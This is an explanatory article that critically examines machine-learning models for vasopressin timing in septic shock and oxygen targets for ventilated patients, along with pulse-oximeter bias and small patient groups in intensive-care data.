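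The reward also favors vasopressin. The drug raises blood pressure, which lets staff reduce norepinephrine, and both changes earn points even if the patient is no more likely to survive. The standard SOFA score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin, so replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin can improve the score by itself. The reward has no separate penalty for vasopressin's possible harms, such as an irregular heartbeat or loss of blood supply to the fingers or gut. A doctor or patient who worried about those harms would want a different reward, which might produce a different rule.

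Rewarding only survival, as the AI Clinician did, would give the algorithm less to learn from. It would also not be neutral, because it would treat survival with severe disability as equal to full recovery. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on patients' later mental or physical condition, so their reward could not include it.

### Whom the model would treat

The team compared the model's recommendations with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients in three other datasets: MIMIC-IV, eICU and one from University of Pittsburgh Medical Center hospitals. Figures below the first row are medians at the time doctors started vasopressin or the model recommended it.

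| | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The one-hour difference in timing is small, and in the Boston data the model would have started the drug later than doctors did. The model's recommendations differ from doctors' decisions mainly in which patients get the drug at all. The model would have started it in at least 5,698 patients whose doctors never did, more than half of the total.

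The model can improve outcomes only where it disagrees with doctors, because copying their decisions would not change anyone's treatment. Doctors also have no consensus on vasopressin. They started it in 20% of the eICU patients and almost half of the Boston patients.

But the rule recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients, so it hardly selects among them, and the earlier trials found no survival benefit for the average patient. Kalimouttou and colleagues reply that patients with milder shock in VASST seemed to do better on vasopressin. The difference in vasopressin's effect between milder and more severe shock could easily be chance (p = 0.10).

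Doctors may also have had good reasons to hold off on vasopressin. The model had no information about the source of the infection, the microbe responsible, or how soon staff controlled the source, for example by draining an abscess. A doctor who knows that a surgeon will drain the abscess within the hour may reasonably wait. The Bottom Line notes that the model also lacked heart ultrasound results and a measure of how quickly color returns to pressed skin. When the model and the doctor disagree, the data cannot show whether the doctor overlooked something or had better information.

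### The lower odds of death

The model scored 31 reward points higher than doctors in the validation data, as estimated by weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients set aside for testing, the interval ran from −48 to 129, which is too wide to show whether the model did better or worse than doctors.

The team also checked, hour by hour, whether the doctor's action matched the model's. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If that ratio applied to a whole stay, it would lower a mortality of 40% to about 35%. Agreement was also associated with lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47), but not with the odds of mechanical ventilation (1.00).

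To make the patients comparable, the team gave extra weight to decisions that were unusual for a patient's recorded condition. If similar patients had a 10% chance of getting vasopressin in a given hour, one who did get it counts as ten. Because the model's recommendations differ from doctors' decisions so often, a few patients can dominate the result. The team capped the largest weights, which introduces some bias, and The Bottom Line asked how many weights this affected. It also objected that the learning algorithm had no penalty for choosing actions that doctors had never taken in a similar state.

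The odds ratio was sensitive to the team's choices. The results were no longer statistically significant when the team gave every part of the reward the same weight, or when it used two-hour steps. The odds ratio rose from 0.81 to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11, when the team used a discount factor of 0.95 per hour instead of 0.99. With that change, a reward a day away counts for 29% of its value instead of 79%. These results make 0.81 look like the result of one favorable specification, though they do not show that the model is useless.

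Treatment that agreed with each of three simple rules was associated with worse survival than doctors' own decisions. The rules were to start vasopressin when lactate was above 4, when the norepinephrine dose was above 0.7, or when blood pressure was still below 65 after 12 hours. All three delay vasopressin until shock is severe or prolonged, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model does better than a fixed low threshold, such as starting everyone at a norepinephrine dose of 0.2, which any hospital could adopt without machine learning.

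### What the checks for confounding can rule out

Readers of the study drew different conclusions. ESICM concluded that algorithm-guided decisions may be better than clinical judgment. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said that the study does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. Which conclusion is right depends largely on how well the team dealt with confounding.

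One of its checks was the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole association. For a risk ratio below 1, with R as its inverse, the formula is

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, so an odds ratio of 0.81 becomes a risk ratio of 0.90. Its inverse, R, is 1.11, which gives an E of 1.46, the value that Kalimouttou and colleagues report. The same calculation for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives an E of about 1.27. An unrecorded factor of that strength could remove statistical significance.

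The paper describes the factor needed to explain away the apparent benefit as one that increases both agreement with the model and mortality, but such a factor would hide a benefit. A factor that creates a false benefit must make agreement more likely and death less likely, or the reverse. Attentive care could do this, and the team itself suggests that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring.

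Suppose that vasopressin has no effect on mortality, but that staff quickly control the infection's source in 80% of patients whose care agrees with the model and 50% of the others. If 30% of patients die after quick control and 45% after slow control, mortality is 33% with agreement and 37.5% without it. The odds ratio is 0.82, almost the published figure. That would be a large gap in care, but several smaller gaps could together have the same effect.

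The team also ran negative controls, which repeat an analysis where no effect should appear. In one, the outcome was whether death came in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour, and agreement with the model made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This test can expose some faults in the statistical method, but it does little to detect confounding by severity, because how sick patients are doesn't affect whether they die in an odd or even hour.

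The other negative control replaced the model's advice with a rule to start vasopressin two hours after shock began (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). A negative control should have no effect, so this rule is an odd choice because early vasopressin could affect survival. The result is more useful as a hint that starting early is not enough by itself. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reported that outcomes worsened when doctors started even earlier than the model advised, but the two-hour rule showed no clear harm.

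Restricting the analysis to certain patients is a better check. The results were similar among patients for whom the model recommended vasopressin and who received it. The decision to give the drug at all cannot distort the comparison here, but the reasons for giving it sooner or later still can. Among patients whose doctors started it within 12 hours, agreement with the model showed no clear benefit. That group includes more than half of those who got the drug, since doctors started it at a median of five hours. When the team added hospital and intensive-care unit characteristics for the Pittsburgh patients, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval that just included no effect (0.75 to 1.01).

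None of these checks recovers the missing facts about the infection, and other observational studies do not resolve the matter. ESICM cites an analysis of MIMIC patients in which starting vasopressin below a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 was associated with lower mortality, but OVISS used some of the same data. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, attributes such associations to how ill patients are when they get the drug, rather than to its timing. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, reports more complications when doctors started vasopressin below 0.25 than when they withheld it above that dose, but only 19 patients started it that early.

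### Results by sex, race and age

Kalimouttou and colleagues found no significant differences in the recommendations, or in the estimated results of following them, between men and women, between patients under 65 and older ones, or among Black patients, white patients and everyone else.

Similar recommendation rates are weak evidence of fairness, because the rule recommends vasopressin for 87% of all patients, which leaves little room for groups to differ. Similar estimated results are better evidence, but they are subject to the same confounding as the main analysis, and a comparison of smaller groups can miss a moderate difference. The third racial category combined Asian, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander patients with those of unknown race, so the average could hide a failure in any one group. The team acknowledges that the model may work less well for groups under-represented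 in its training data, which included no patients from low- or middle-income countries.

### Trials of earlier vasopressin

Two randomized trials come close to addressing the question by sending prompts to clinicians, who then decide. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of the larger one, VASSPR. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between two recommendations: add vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, or wait until 0.4.

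The hospitals built the current threshold into their standard orders for septic shock, and a pop-up offered the order to clinicians who had left vasopressin out. Once a clinician had placed the order, nurses started the drug when the dose reached the threshold. Clinicians could also choose another threshold or no vasopressin. Peltan and colleagues gave this choice as one reason the trial posed minimal risk and could go ahead without individual consent.

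VASSPR, which now has results, enrolled 3,959 patients, up from a planned 2,050. After 28 days, 31.8% had died under the lower threshold and 33.0% under the higher one, according to HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026). A simple calculation that ignores the grouping of patients by hospital gives this difference a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. A 5-point reduction, roughly what the OVISS odds ratio implies, is therefore unlikely for this strategy, but a smaller benefit is possible. Infosalus' *Sepsis* reports slightly more cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, with the lower threshold. Heart ultrasound, which the OVISS data lacked, can help doctors recognize patients at risk of this.

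The prompts clearly changed treatment. Among patients likely to be affected by the choice of threshold, 68.0% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher one. The median peak doses of other vasopressors before vasopressin were 0.14 and 0.34, respectively.

The Cleveland Clinic pilot has not reported results. DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a copy of the pilot's registration updated in March 2026, shows it still recruiting 300 patients in one intensive-care unit. Software in the electronic record randomizes patients to early or usual timing, based on their norepinephrine dose. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes the main aim as testing whether the prompts can produce two groups that start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. The pilot is not designed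 to settle which timing is better for patients.

Both trials test dose thresholds, not the OVISS model. VASSPR is still evidence against the simplest reading of OVISS, that doctors generally wait too long, because the doses in its two groups differed by about as much as the model's and the doctors' did in OVISS. But the share of patients who got the drug differed by only 25 percentage points in VASSPR, compared with 56 in OVISS, which would make any benefit look smaller.

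As with the AI Clinician, a trial average cannot show whether the model picks out the right patients. Researchers could use VASSPR's records to help test this by running the model on patients whose norepinephrine dose had reached 0.1 but not 0.4. If the model's advice is good, the lower threshold should have reduced deaths only among patients for whom it recommended starting vasopressin. The VASSPR team plans to share anonymized data on request. The test would also need the trained model, but The Bottom Line notes that the OVISS data-sharing statement lists no data as available.

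## Oxygen targets: individual effects estimated from randomized trials

The AI Clinician and OVISS learned from patients whose doctors had chosen the treatment, so the doctors' reasons could distort the estimates. A randomized trial avoids this confounding because chance decides who gets which treatment. In *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults*, Buell, Spicer and colleagues (2024) used two such trials to estimate which patients on ventilators do better with less oxygen and which do better with more.

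Staff adjust a ventilator's oxygen to reach a target SpO2, the blood oxygen saturation that a pulse oximeter measures. Too little oxygen damages organs, and too much may also cause harm. In UChicago Medicine's *Personalized oxygenation could improve outcomes for patients on ventilators*, Buell explains that standard care allows any saturation from 88% to 100%. Several trials had found similar results with lower and higher targets. Buell's team suspected that lower targets helped some patients and harmed others.

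### Training on one trial, testing on another

The team trained its model on PILOT, a trial at one US hospital in which the emergency department and an intensive-care unit switched between three SpO2 targets in random order. They left out the middle target, leaving 808 patients with a target of 90% and 874 with a target of 98%. They tested the model on ICU-ROX, which had randomized 965 patients in 21 units in Australia and New Zealand. In its lower-target group, patients received the least oxygen that kept SpO2 above 90%. In the other group, clinicians gave oxygen as they saw fit.

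The model uses only information from before the trial treatment began, including age, sex, diagnosis, vital signs, ventilator settings, a blood test of kidney function and an estimated risk of death. Blood pressure, heart rate, age and blood carbon dioxide influenced its estimates most.

The learning method, called the R-learner, searches for the function τ(x) that makes this sum as small as possible:

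Σ [(Y − m(x)) − (W − e) τ(x)]²

Y is 1 if the patient died within 28 days and 0 otherwise. W is 1 for the lower target and 0 for the higher one. m(x) is the risk of death for patients with characteristics x, averaged over both targets, and e is the probability of getting the lower target. In a trial, e comes from the design (about one half here), whereas the OVISS team had to estimate it from doctors' behavior. The result, τ(x), is the individualized treatment effect of the lower target.

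Suppose m(x) is 30%. For a patient who dies on the lower target, Y − m(x) is 0.7 and W − e is 0.5, so the effect that fits this patient exactly is 1.4, an impossible 140 percentage points. For a patient who survives on the lower target, it is −0.6. Only the average over many similar patients is informative. If 35% of them die on the lower target and 25% on the higher one, the values average 0.10, the correct effect. A model that divides 1,682 patients by many characteristics at once has few similar patients to average over, so chance differences can easily look like a pattern.

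The team compared six algorithms within the PILOT trial and tested only the best one on a second trial, ICU-ROX, so they could not pick the algorithm that happened to do well there. However, nobody knows whether the other five would have produced the same result.

### Deaths by predicted benefit

Among the ICU-ROX patients, the estimated effect of a lower target ranged from a 27.2-percentage-point decrease in 28-day mortality to a 34.4-percentage-point increase. Nobody can check the estimate for a single patient, because each patient was assigned only one of the two targets. Buell and colleagues therefore ranked the patients by estimated effect, split them into thirds and compared the randomized groups within each third.

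| Model's prediction | Deaths, lower target | Deaths, higher target | Difference in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower target better | 54 of 165 (32.7%) | 61 of 157 (38.9%) | −6.1 (−16.5 to 4.3) |
| Little difference | 47 of 164 (28.7%) | 45 of 158 (28.5%) | 0.2 (−9.6 to 10.0) |
| Higher target better | 51 of 155 (32.9%) | 33 of 166 (19.9%) | 13.0 (3.5 to 22.6) |

The differences between the thirds follow the predicted order. The test for effect modification gave P = .02, so if the model's ranking were unrelated to the effect of oxygen, differences this large would arise in about 1 in 50 trials. Severity cannot explain them, because patients within each third were randomly assigned their targets.

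However, the harm from a lower target in the last third is statistically significant by itself, but the benefit in the first third is not. The table also shows only average differences, of 6 and 13 points, so it doesn't confirm the extreme estimates, such as a 34-point rise for any one patient. The model scored 0.55 (95% CI 0.50 to 0.60) on a measure of how well it ranks patients by benefit, where 0.5 is chance. Even a perfect model would score well below 1, because luck also affects who survives. When the team trained a model on ICU-ROX and tested it on PILOT, it performed worse, which they attribute to ICU-ROX having fewer patients.

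### How many deaths the model might prevent

Buell and colleagues estimate that mortality would have been 6.4 percentage points lower (95% CI 1.9 to 10.9) if every ICU-ROX patient had received the oxygen target the model favored instead of their randomly assigned one. In an editorial that UChicago Medicine quotes, the critical-care specialist Derek Angus wrote that "the consequences are staggering" if the results are true and apply elsewhere.

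The counts in the table suggest a smaller gain. If everyone in the first third had received the lower target and everyone in the last third the higher one, with no change in the middle third, about 261 of the 965 patients would have died instead of 291, a reduction of 3.1 percentage points. The gain is modest because about half the patients had received the favored target by chance. A reduction of 6.4 points would also require mortality in the middle third to fall from 28.6% to about 19%, although the model predicted little effect there.

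The published figure of 6.4 percentage points appears instead to be the difference in mortality between following the model and doing the opposite. If everyone in the first and last thirds had received the target the model advised against, about 323 patients would have died, compared with 261 if they had received the recommended target.

The higher-target group in ICU-ROX received usual care, so a hospital with similar practices that followed the model would change treatment mainly for patients in the first third. A 6.1-point reduction in mortality among a third of patients would be about 2 points overall, or 20 lives per 1,000 patients, but this estimate depends entirely on the result that was not statistically significant.

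### What a null average can hide

*Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* (Martin, Gould and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of UK-ROX, which included more patients than all earlier trials of oxygen targets combined. The trial randomized 16,500 people in 97 British intensive care units to an SpO2 target of 90% or usual care. By 90 days, 35.4% of patients had died with the lower target and 34.9% with usual care. The adjusted difference was 0.7 percentage points (95% CI −0.7 to 2.0).

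This result rules out a large average benefit. But as with the trial of early vasopressors in septic shock, the same average could occur if the treatment affected no one or if it helped some patients and harmed others. If a lower target cut mortality from 40% to 30% in one type of patient and raised it from 30% to 40% in another, equally common type, mortality would be 35% in both arms of a trial.

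The effects cancel here only because the two types are equally common and respond equally strongly. A trial with many more patients of the first type would favor the lower target. So each precise null result in a different mix of patients makes large opposite effects less likely. Trials limited to a single diagnosis are especially informative.

Sepsis is one such test. The model placed 43 of the 96 ICU-ROX patients with sepsis in the third that should do better with a higher target, and 20 in the third that should do better with a lower one. If each patient had the average effect seen in their third, a lower target would raise mortality in sepsis by about 4.6 percentage points. UK-ROX included 5,443 patients with sepsis, enough to measure the effect to within about 2.5 points. Martin and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between diagnoses, ethnic groups or levels of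 severity, though they note that the trend in sepsis was in the direction the model predicts.

UK-ROX could have missed a real effect because its two groups received fairly similar treatment. Average SpO2 was 93.3% with the lower target and 95.1% with usual care. The gap was small partly because British doctors already gave less oxygen than the comparison groups in earlier trials had received. A smaller gap in oxygen levels would probably produce a smaller difference in deaths.

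Cardiac arrest offers another test of the model because it can starve the brain of oxygen, and the model tended to favor lower targets for patients with that kind of injury. The LOGICAL trial randomized 1,840 unconscious patients to conservative or liberal oxygen treatment after cardiac arrest. Chapman (2026) reports in *Oxygen targets don’t change outcomes after cardiac arrest* that the conservative group spent a median of 16 hours at an SpO2 of 97% or more, compared with 37 hours for the liberal group. Six months later, 38.2% of the conservative group and 39.7% of the liberal group had survived with a good functional outcome.

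This is strong evidence against restricting oxygen for everyone after cardiac arrest, but very weak evidence against the model. Of the 166 ICU-ROX patients with brain injury from lack of oxygen, the model placed 84 in the third expected to benefit from a lower target and 36 in the third expected to be harmed by it. The harm in the latter group was about twice as large as the benefit in the former, so the same calculation as for sepsis gives an average benefit of only 0.2 points. A doctor who replaced the model with a rule such as "less oxygen for brain injury" would lose whatever value the model has.

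### How often such findings hold up

The PATH statement, an expert panel's 2020 guidance, distinguishes two ways of predicting treatment effects from trials. Risk modeling sorts patients by their risk of a bad outcome and measures the treatment's effect at each level. For example, a drug that prevents a fifth of deaths saves 10 in 100 patients whose risk of death is 50%, but only 1 in 100 whose risk is 5%. Effect modeling, the approach behind the oxygen model, estimates the effect directly from many characteristics. The panel warned that effect models are prone to false positives. It advised testing them on outside data and urged particular caution when a trial finds no average effect, as PILOT did.

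Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed studies that cited this guidance. They found claims that the treatment worked differently for different patients in 31 of 41 effect-modeling analyses, and judged 10 of those claims credible. Of the 12 analyses that concerned trials with no average effect, 11 included such a claim, and the reviewers judged three credible, including the one based on the oxygen model.

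Only 10 of the 31 claims had a test on outside data. The reviewers judged nine of those 10 credible, compared with one of the other 21, so most of the claims they did not find credible had no such test. The oxygen model therefore belongs to a small group with much better support than usual. However, the reviewers gave outside tests a lot of weight in their scoring, and researchers may not publish models that fail them. Nobody knows how many such failures are missing from the group.

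More direct evidence of unreliability comes from repeated analyses of the same data. Selby and colleagues describe two analyses that applied the same kind of algorithm to the same blood-pressure trials, but only one found that effects varied among patients. In a trial of two anti-clotting drugs, one team found three patient characteristics that changed the drugs' relative effect, while another applied four algorithms and found none.

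*Comparison of machine learning clustering algorithms for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effect* (Sinha, Spicer and colleagues, 2021) examined trials in severe lung failure. According to the review, its results differed between algorithms and even within one algorithm when the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the algorithm's random choices, was changed. Of the 12 analyses of trials with no average effect, this was the only one that did not claim that effects varied between patients.

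Three members of that team also worked on the oxygen model, which averages five versions with different random seeds. Averaging makes the estimates more stable but does not ensure they are correct. Buell and colleagues add that earlier research also suggested a benefit from higher targets in sepsis. But that research analyzed ICU-ROX, the trial they used for their test, so it is not independent support.

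### Tests on larger trials

No test of the model on a third trial appears to have been published. UK-ROX could provide a far more precise test than ICU-ROX. With its patients split into thirds, each difference could be measured to within about 2.5 points, compared with about 10 in ICU-ROX. A 13-point harm would probably be detectable even if it were halved by the smaller difference in oxygen between UK-ROX's treatment groups. One obstacle is that the physiological measurements used in UK-ROX's severity scores come from the first 24 hours of intensive care, so some may have been taken after the oxygen treatment began. Before the trial ended, Martin and colleagues planned a machine-learning analysis of how effects vary between patients, but the results do not appear to have been published yet.

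Mega-ROX, which compares conservative with liberal oxygen therapy, is larger still. The Medical Research Institute of New Zealand (MRINZ), which leads Mega-ROX, announced that the trial had reached 40,000 participants in 137 intensive-care units. Mega-ROX includes separate trials for sepsis, brain injury and cardiac arrest (the cardiac arrest trial is called LOGICAL). No main result appears to have been published by early December 2026. In *Heterogeneity of treatment effect* (2025), Martin and a UK-ROX colleague wrote that they expected data from these two trials to improve models of this kind.

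### Using the estimate now, and a trial that would justify more

Few clinicians could consult the model today. According to UChicago Medicine, Buell hopes for an online calculator after much more validation. A clinician who had the model's estimate could reasonably treat it as a weak reason to choose one oxygen target over another within the range that standard care already allows.

The model's estimate deserves more weight when it weighs against a low target, because the ICU-ROX evidence is strongest there and following the estimate usually means continuing usual care. An estimate that favors a low target has weaker support and would change what most patients receive. In either case, clinicians should consider the direction of the estimate and largely ignore its size. They should also remember that pulse oximeters can read too high in patients with darker skin, so a target of 90% may give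 these patients less oxygen than intended.

Before clinicians could follow the model by default, a trial would need to randomize patients to the model's target or to usual care. If mortality under usual care is 29%, a trial with the conventional 80% chance of detecting a real effect would need about 1,500 patients to detect the published 6.4-point reduction, but about 16,000 to detect the 2-point reduction that the ICU-ROX counts suggest. A trial planned around the published figure could therefore easily miss a smaller but worthwhile benefit.

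A cheaper design would enroll only patients for whom the model favors a low target and randomize them to that target or usual care. If the 6.1-point benefit is real, about 1,900 patients would be enough. This trial would test the advice that changes practice most. A clear reduction in deaths would justify making the low target the default for these patients, though clinicians could still depart from it.

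The default would apply only to the kinds of patients in the trial. In UK-ROX, doctors could exclude a patient if they thought a low target was clearly necessary or clearly dangerous, and Martin and colleagues report that doctors excluded a sizable share of potential participants this way. If doctors did the same in a trial of the model, the trial would not show whether the model or the doctor chooses better for the excluded patients.

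## Pulse oximeters and under-represented patients: bias in intensive-care data

The oxygen targets in these trials are pulse-oximeter readings, and a pulse oximeter only estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. It shines red and infrared light through a finger and calculates the saturation from how much of each the tissue absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light, which is why the device can read too high in patients with darker skin. An arterial blood gas test is more accurate because a machine measures the saturation directly in blood drawn from an artery.

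A faulty reading enters the patient's record and then the training data of any model built from that record. This is one source of algorithmic bias, meaning output that is systematically worse or unfair for some group of patients. Other sources are which patients are in the data and how hospitals tested, treated and described them.

### How often oximeters miss low oxygen

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip devices on 903 patients in 24 English intensive-care units. They measured skin tone with an optical instrument instead of using recorded race. At the same true saturation, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin, depending on the device.

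Even a small bias in pulse oximeter readings can matter because doctors act on thresholds. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on dark skin, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin. A hypothetical example shows how a small shift can produce a large difference. If the true saturation is 92% and readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16% of them exceed 94%. If every reading is 1.5 points higher, about 40% do.

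The same shift causes fewer false alarms in patients with dark skin. The devices also tended to read too low at high saturations, where a higher reading can be more accurate. The NHS had supplied these oximeters for home use, so the figures do not apply directly to intensive-care monitors.

Hospital records show the same problem less precisely, because researchers have to use recorded race as a stand-in for skin tone. In *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) examined 87,971 hospital stays in five databases, including MIMIC and eICU. They defined hidden hypoxemia as a true saturation below 88% with an oximeter reading of 88% or more, and found it in 6.9% of Black patients, 6.0% of Hispanic patients, and 4.9% of both Asian and white patients.

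The size of the gap depends on how hidden hypoxemia is defined. Wong and colleagues cite an earlier study that counted only readings from 92% to 96% and found hidden hypoxemia almost three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* summarizes another intensive-care study, which found hidden hypoxemia in 6.2% of Black patients, 3.6% of white patients, and 6.6% of Asian and American Indian patients.

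### Effects on treatment

During the COVID-19 pandemic, eligibility for some treatments depended on a patient's oxygen saturation. Fawzy, Wu and colleagues studied 7,126 patients to see whether oximeter errors had delayed these treatments. According to the summary by Johns Hopkins Medicine, *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification* (2022), staff never recognized that 451 patients were eligible, and 247 of them were Black. When staff did recognize eligibility, they took a median of one hour longer for Black patients than for white patients.

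mHealthIntelligence's *Racial Disparities Exist in Pulse Oximeter Readings* describes a study of 3,069 MIMIC patients in which Asian, Black and Hispanic patients had higher oximeter readings and received less oxygen than white patients. Ganga reports in *Health Care Disparities* that race was no longer associated with the amount of oxygen once the researchers accounted for the gap between the reading and the true saturation. Staff apparently responded to the readings in much the same way for all patients, but the readings were less accurate for some.

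Whether this bias causes deaths is harder to establish. In the data of Wong and colleagues, 20.6% of Black patients with hidden hypoxemia died in hospital, compared with 14.7% of other Black patients. Among white patients the figures were 26.1% and 15.0%. The association with death persisted after adjustment for age, sex and organ failure, but patients with hidden hypoxemia also had worse lung function, and some confounding probably remains. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found insufficient evidence for firm conclusions about unequal harm.

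The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect the accuracy of pulse oximeters. It proposed new testing recommendations in January 2025, but FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* still lists them as a draft, and no final version appears to have been published by early December 2026. The FDA's 2013 guidance remains in place until the recommendations are final. According to Martin, Doidge and colleagues, the draft recommends tests on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, while the current international standard requires only 10 people and does not mention skin tone. They object that the draft would accept a difference of 1.5 points between light and dark skin, which is about the largest difference they found.

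Philips (2026) announced FDA clearance of a sensor whose accuracy, the company says, differs by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin. But new sensors cannot correct the readings already in MIMIC and eICU.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong estimate

If an oximeter reads three points too high and staff keep a patient at 88% to 92% on the monitor, the patient's true saturation is 85% to 89%. Three points is well above the average error. Healio's *Inaccurate pulse oximetry readings delay COVID-19 therapy for Black patients* (2023) reports that oximeters overestimated saturation by 0.93 points more in Black patients than in white patients. But individual readings vary widely around that average, so errors of three points occur.

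In most models, the oximeter's error distorts the model's information about the patient. A patient whose true saturation is 91% but whose reading is 94% gets the recommendation meant for people with more oxygen in their blood. In a model that recommends oxygen targets, the error also changes the treatment. Two patients may both be kept at a target reading of 90%, while one has a true saturation of 90% and the other 87%. Randomization does not solve this, because it balances the groups but does not ensure that everyone in a group gets the same treatment.

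Suppose that a target of 90% is harmless when the oximeter is right, but raises mortality by 6 points when the device reads three points too high. If the device misreads this way in 9% of patients and the model's inputs don't identify them, the model will estimate an average harm of about 0.5 points (0.09 × 6) for everyone. A doctor would reasonably ignore an estimate that small, even for the patients whose risk rises by 6 points.

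### Small groups and coarse categories

A model can also fail for an under-represented group, meaning one whose patients are too few or too poorly recorded in the data for the model's output to be reliable or for anyone to check it. These groups can be small, as they were among the patients whose data Kalimouttou and colleagues used to train and test their vasopressin model.

| Patients | Black | White | Other/unknown | Margin, Black patients | Margin, white patients |
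|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (training) | 342 | 1,654 | 1,612 | 10.4 | 4.7 |
| MIMIC-IV | 262 | 1,858 | 936 | 11.9 | 4.5 |
| eICU | 86 | 640 | 184 | 20.7 | 7.6 |
| Pittsburgh | 716 | 4,970 | 565 | 7.2 | 2.7 |

The last two columns give the 95% margin of error, in percentage points either way, for a treatment's effect on mortality. The formula is

1.96 × √(4p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of patients, half of them on each treatment, and p is mortality, here 40%. A drug that cut mortality by 8 points would stand out clearly among the white MIMIC patients. Among the Black patients, the same 8 points would be within the margin of error of 12. Matching the precision for white patients would take seven times as many Black patients. These are also best-case figures, since they assume that chance decided who got the drug and that the model does not split the group any further by age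 or blood pressure.

Small samples also weaken fairness tests, including the one that found no significant racial differences for the vasopressin model. The three outside datasets together include 1,064 Black and 7,468 white patients, and the same formula gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for the difference between the two groups. If following the model lowered mortality by 5 percentage points in white patients and not at all in Black patients, such a comparison would miss the difference about two times in three.

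The imbalance affects training as well as testing. An algorithm that minimizes total error over all patients reduces that error more by fitting the 1,654 white patients in the California data than by fitting the 342 Black patients. Where the two groups respond differently, the model will tend to fit the larger group better.

The "Other/unknown" category pools everyone not recorded as Black or white. It is the second-largest category in three of the four datasets and makes up 45% of the training patients. Suppose that 300 of the 936 such patients in MIMIC-IV belong to one group, and that a treatment raises mortality by 6 percentage points in that group but lowers it by 3 points in the other 636. The average effect is a reduction of about 0.1 points, so a check of the whole category would miss the harm to the 300.

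Recorded race is also a poor guide to skin tone, the trait that affects oximeter readings. *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial* describes one remedy, a collection of acute-care records that includes measured skin tone. Nobody can add this measurement to the MIMIC and eICU records, because those patients left hospital years ago.

### Unequal testing, treatment and access

A model's data include only the measurements that staff chose to take. Wong and colleagues found that staff took at least one arterial blood gas in 5.6% of hospital encounters for white patients, 3.4% for Asian patients, 2.8% for Black patients and 1.9% for Hispanic patients, although organ-failure scores were similar. Many of these encounters were outside intensive care, and part of the gap may reflect which hospitals treated which patients. After the first blood gas, the groups had further tests at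 similar rates.

When staff test a patient less often, a model has older information about that patient. Kalimouttou and colleagues replaced missing values with the last recorded one, so if a patient's lactate has risen from 2 to 5 since the last test, their model still uses 2. The patient then appears healthier than they are, and this error is more likely in groups that staff test less often.

*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) describes another way that differences in treatment can distort predictions. Some hospitals treat very ill patients less aggressively or provide worse care, so more of their patients die. A model trained on records from many hospitals may attribute those deaths to the kinds of patients these hospitals see. If doctors elsewhere respond to its predictions by withdrawing treatment earlier from similar patients, more of those patients die, and later data seem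 to confirm the predictions. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced. Paulus and Kent present it as a risk and do not measure how often it happens.

Intensive-care databases also leave out everyone who never reached intensive care. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* examined 748 adults with COVID-19 at the time they moved to intensive care in a large teaching hospital. Their oximeter readings were similar across ethnic groups, but median true saturation was 94.4% in white patients, 93.0% in Black and mixed-ethnicity patients, and 91.6% in Indian and Pakistani patients. Black and mixed-ethnicity patients also breathed faster, at 31 breaths a minute, as did Indian and Pakistani patients, at 30, compared with 26 for white patients.

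One explanation is that falsely normal readings delayed these patients' transfer to intensive care. Some patients may instead have come to the hospital later in their illness, and the data are not enough to separate the two explanations. Either way, patients from these groups enter the database sicker than their oximeter readings suggest. A model that compares them with white patients who have the same readings could mistake the effects of a late transfer for a poor response to treatment.

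### Few hospitals, one country

Kalimouttou and colleagues used data from 232 hospitals, all in the United States, yet practice varied widely. The median norepinephrine dose at which doctors added vasopressin was 0.28 µg/kg/min in the Boston data and 0.68 in the eICU data. Data from hospitals where doctors start early give a model little evidence about starting late, and vice versa.

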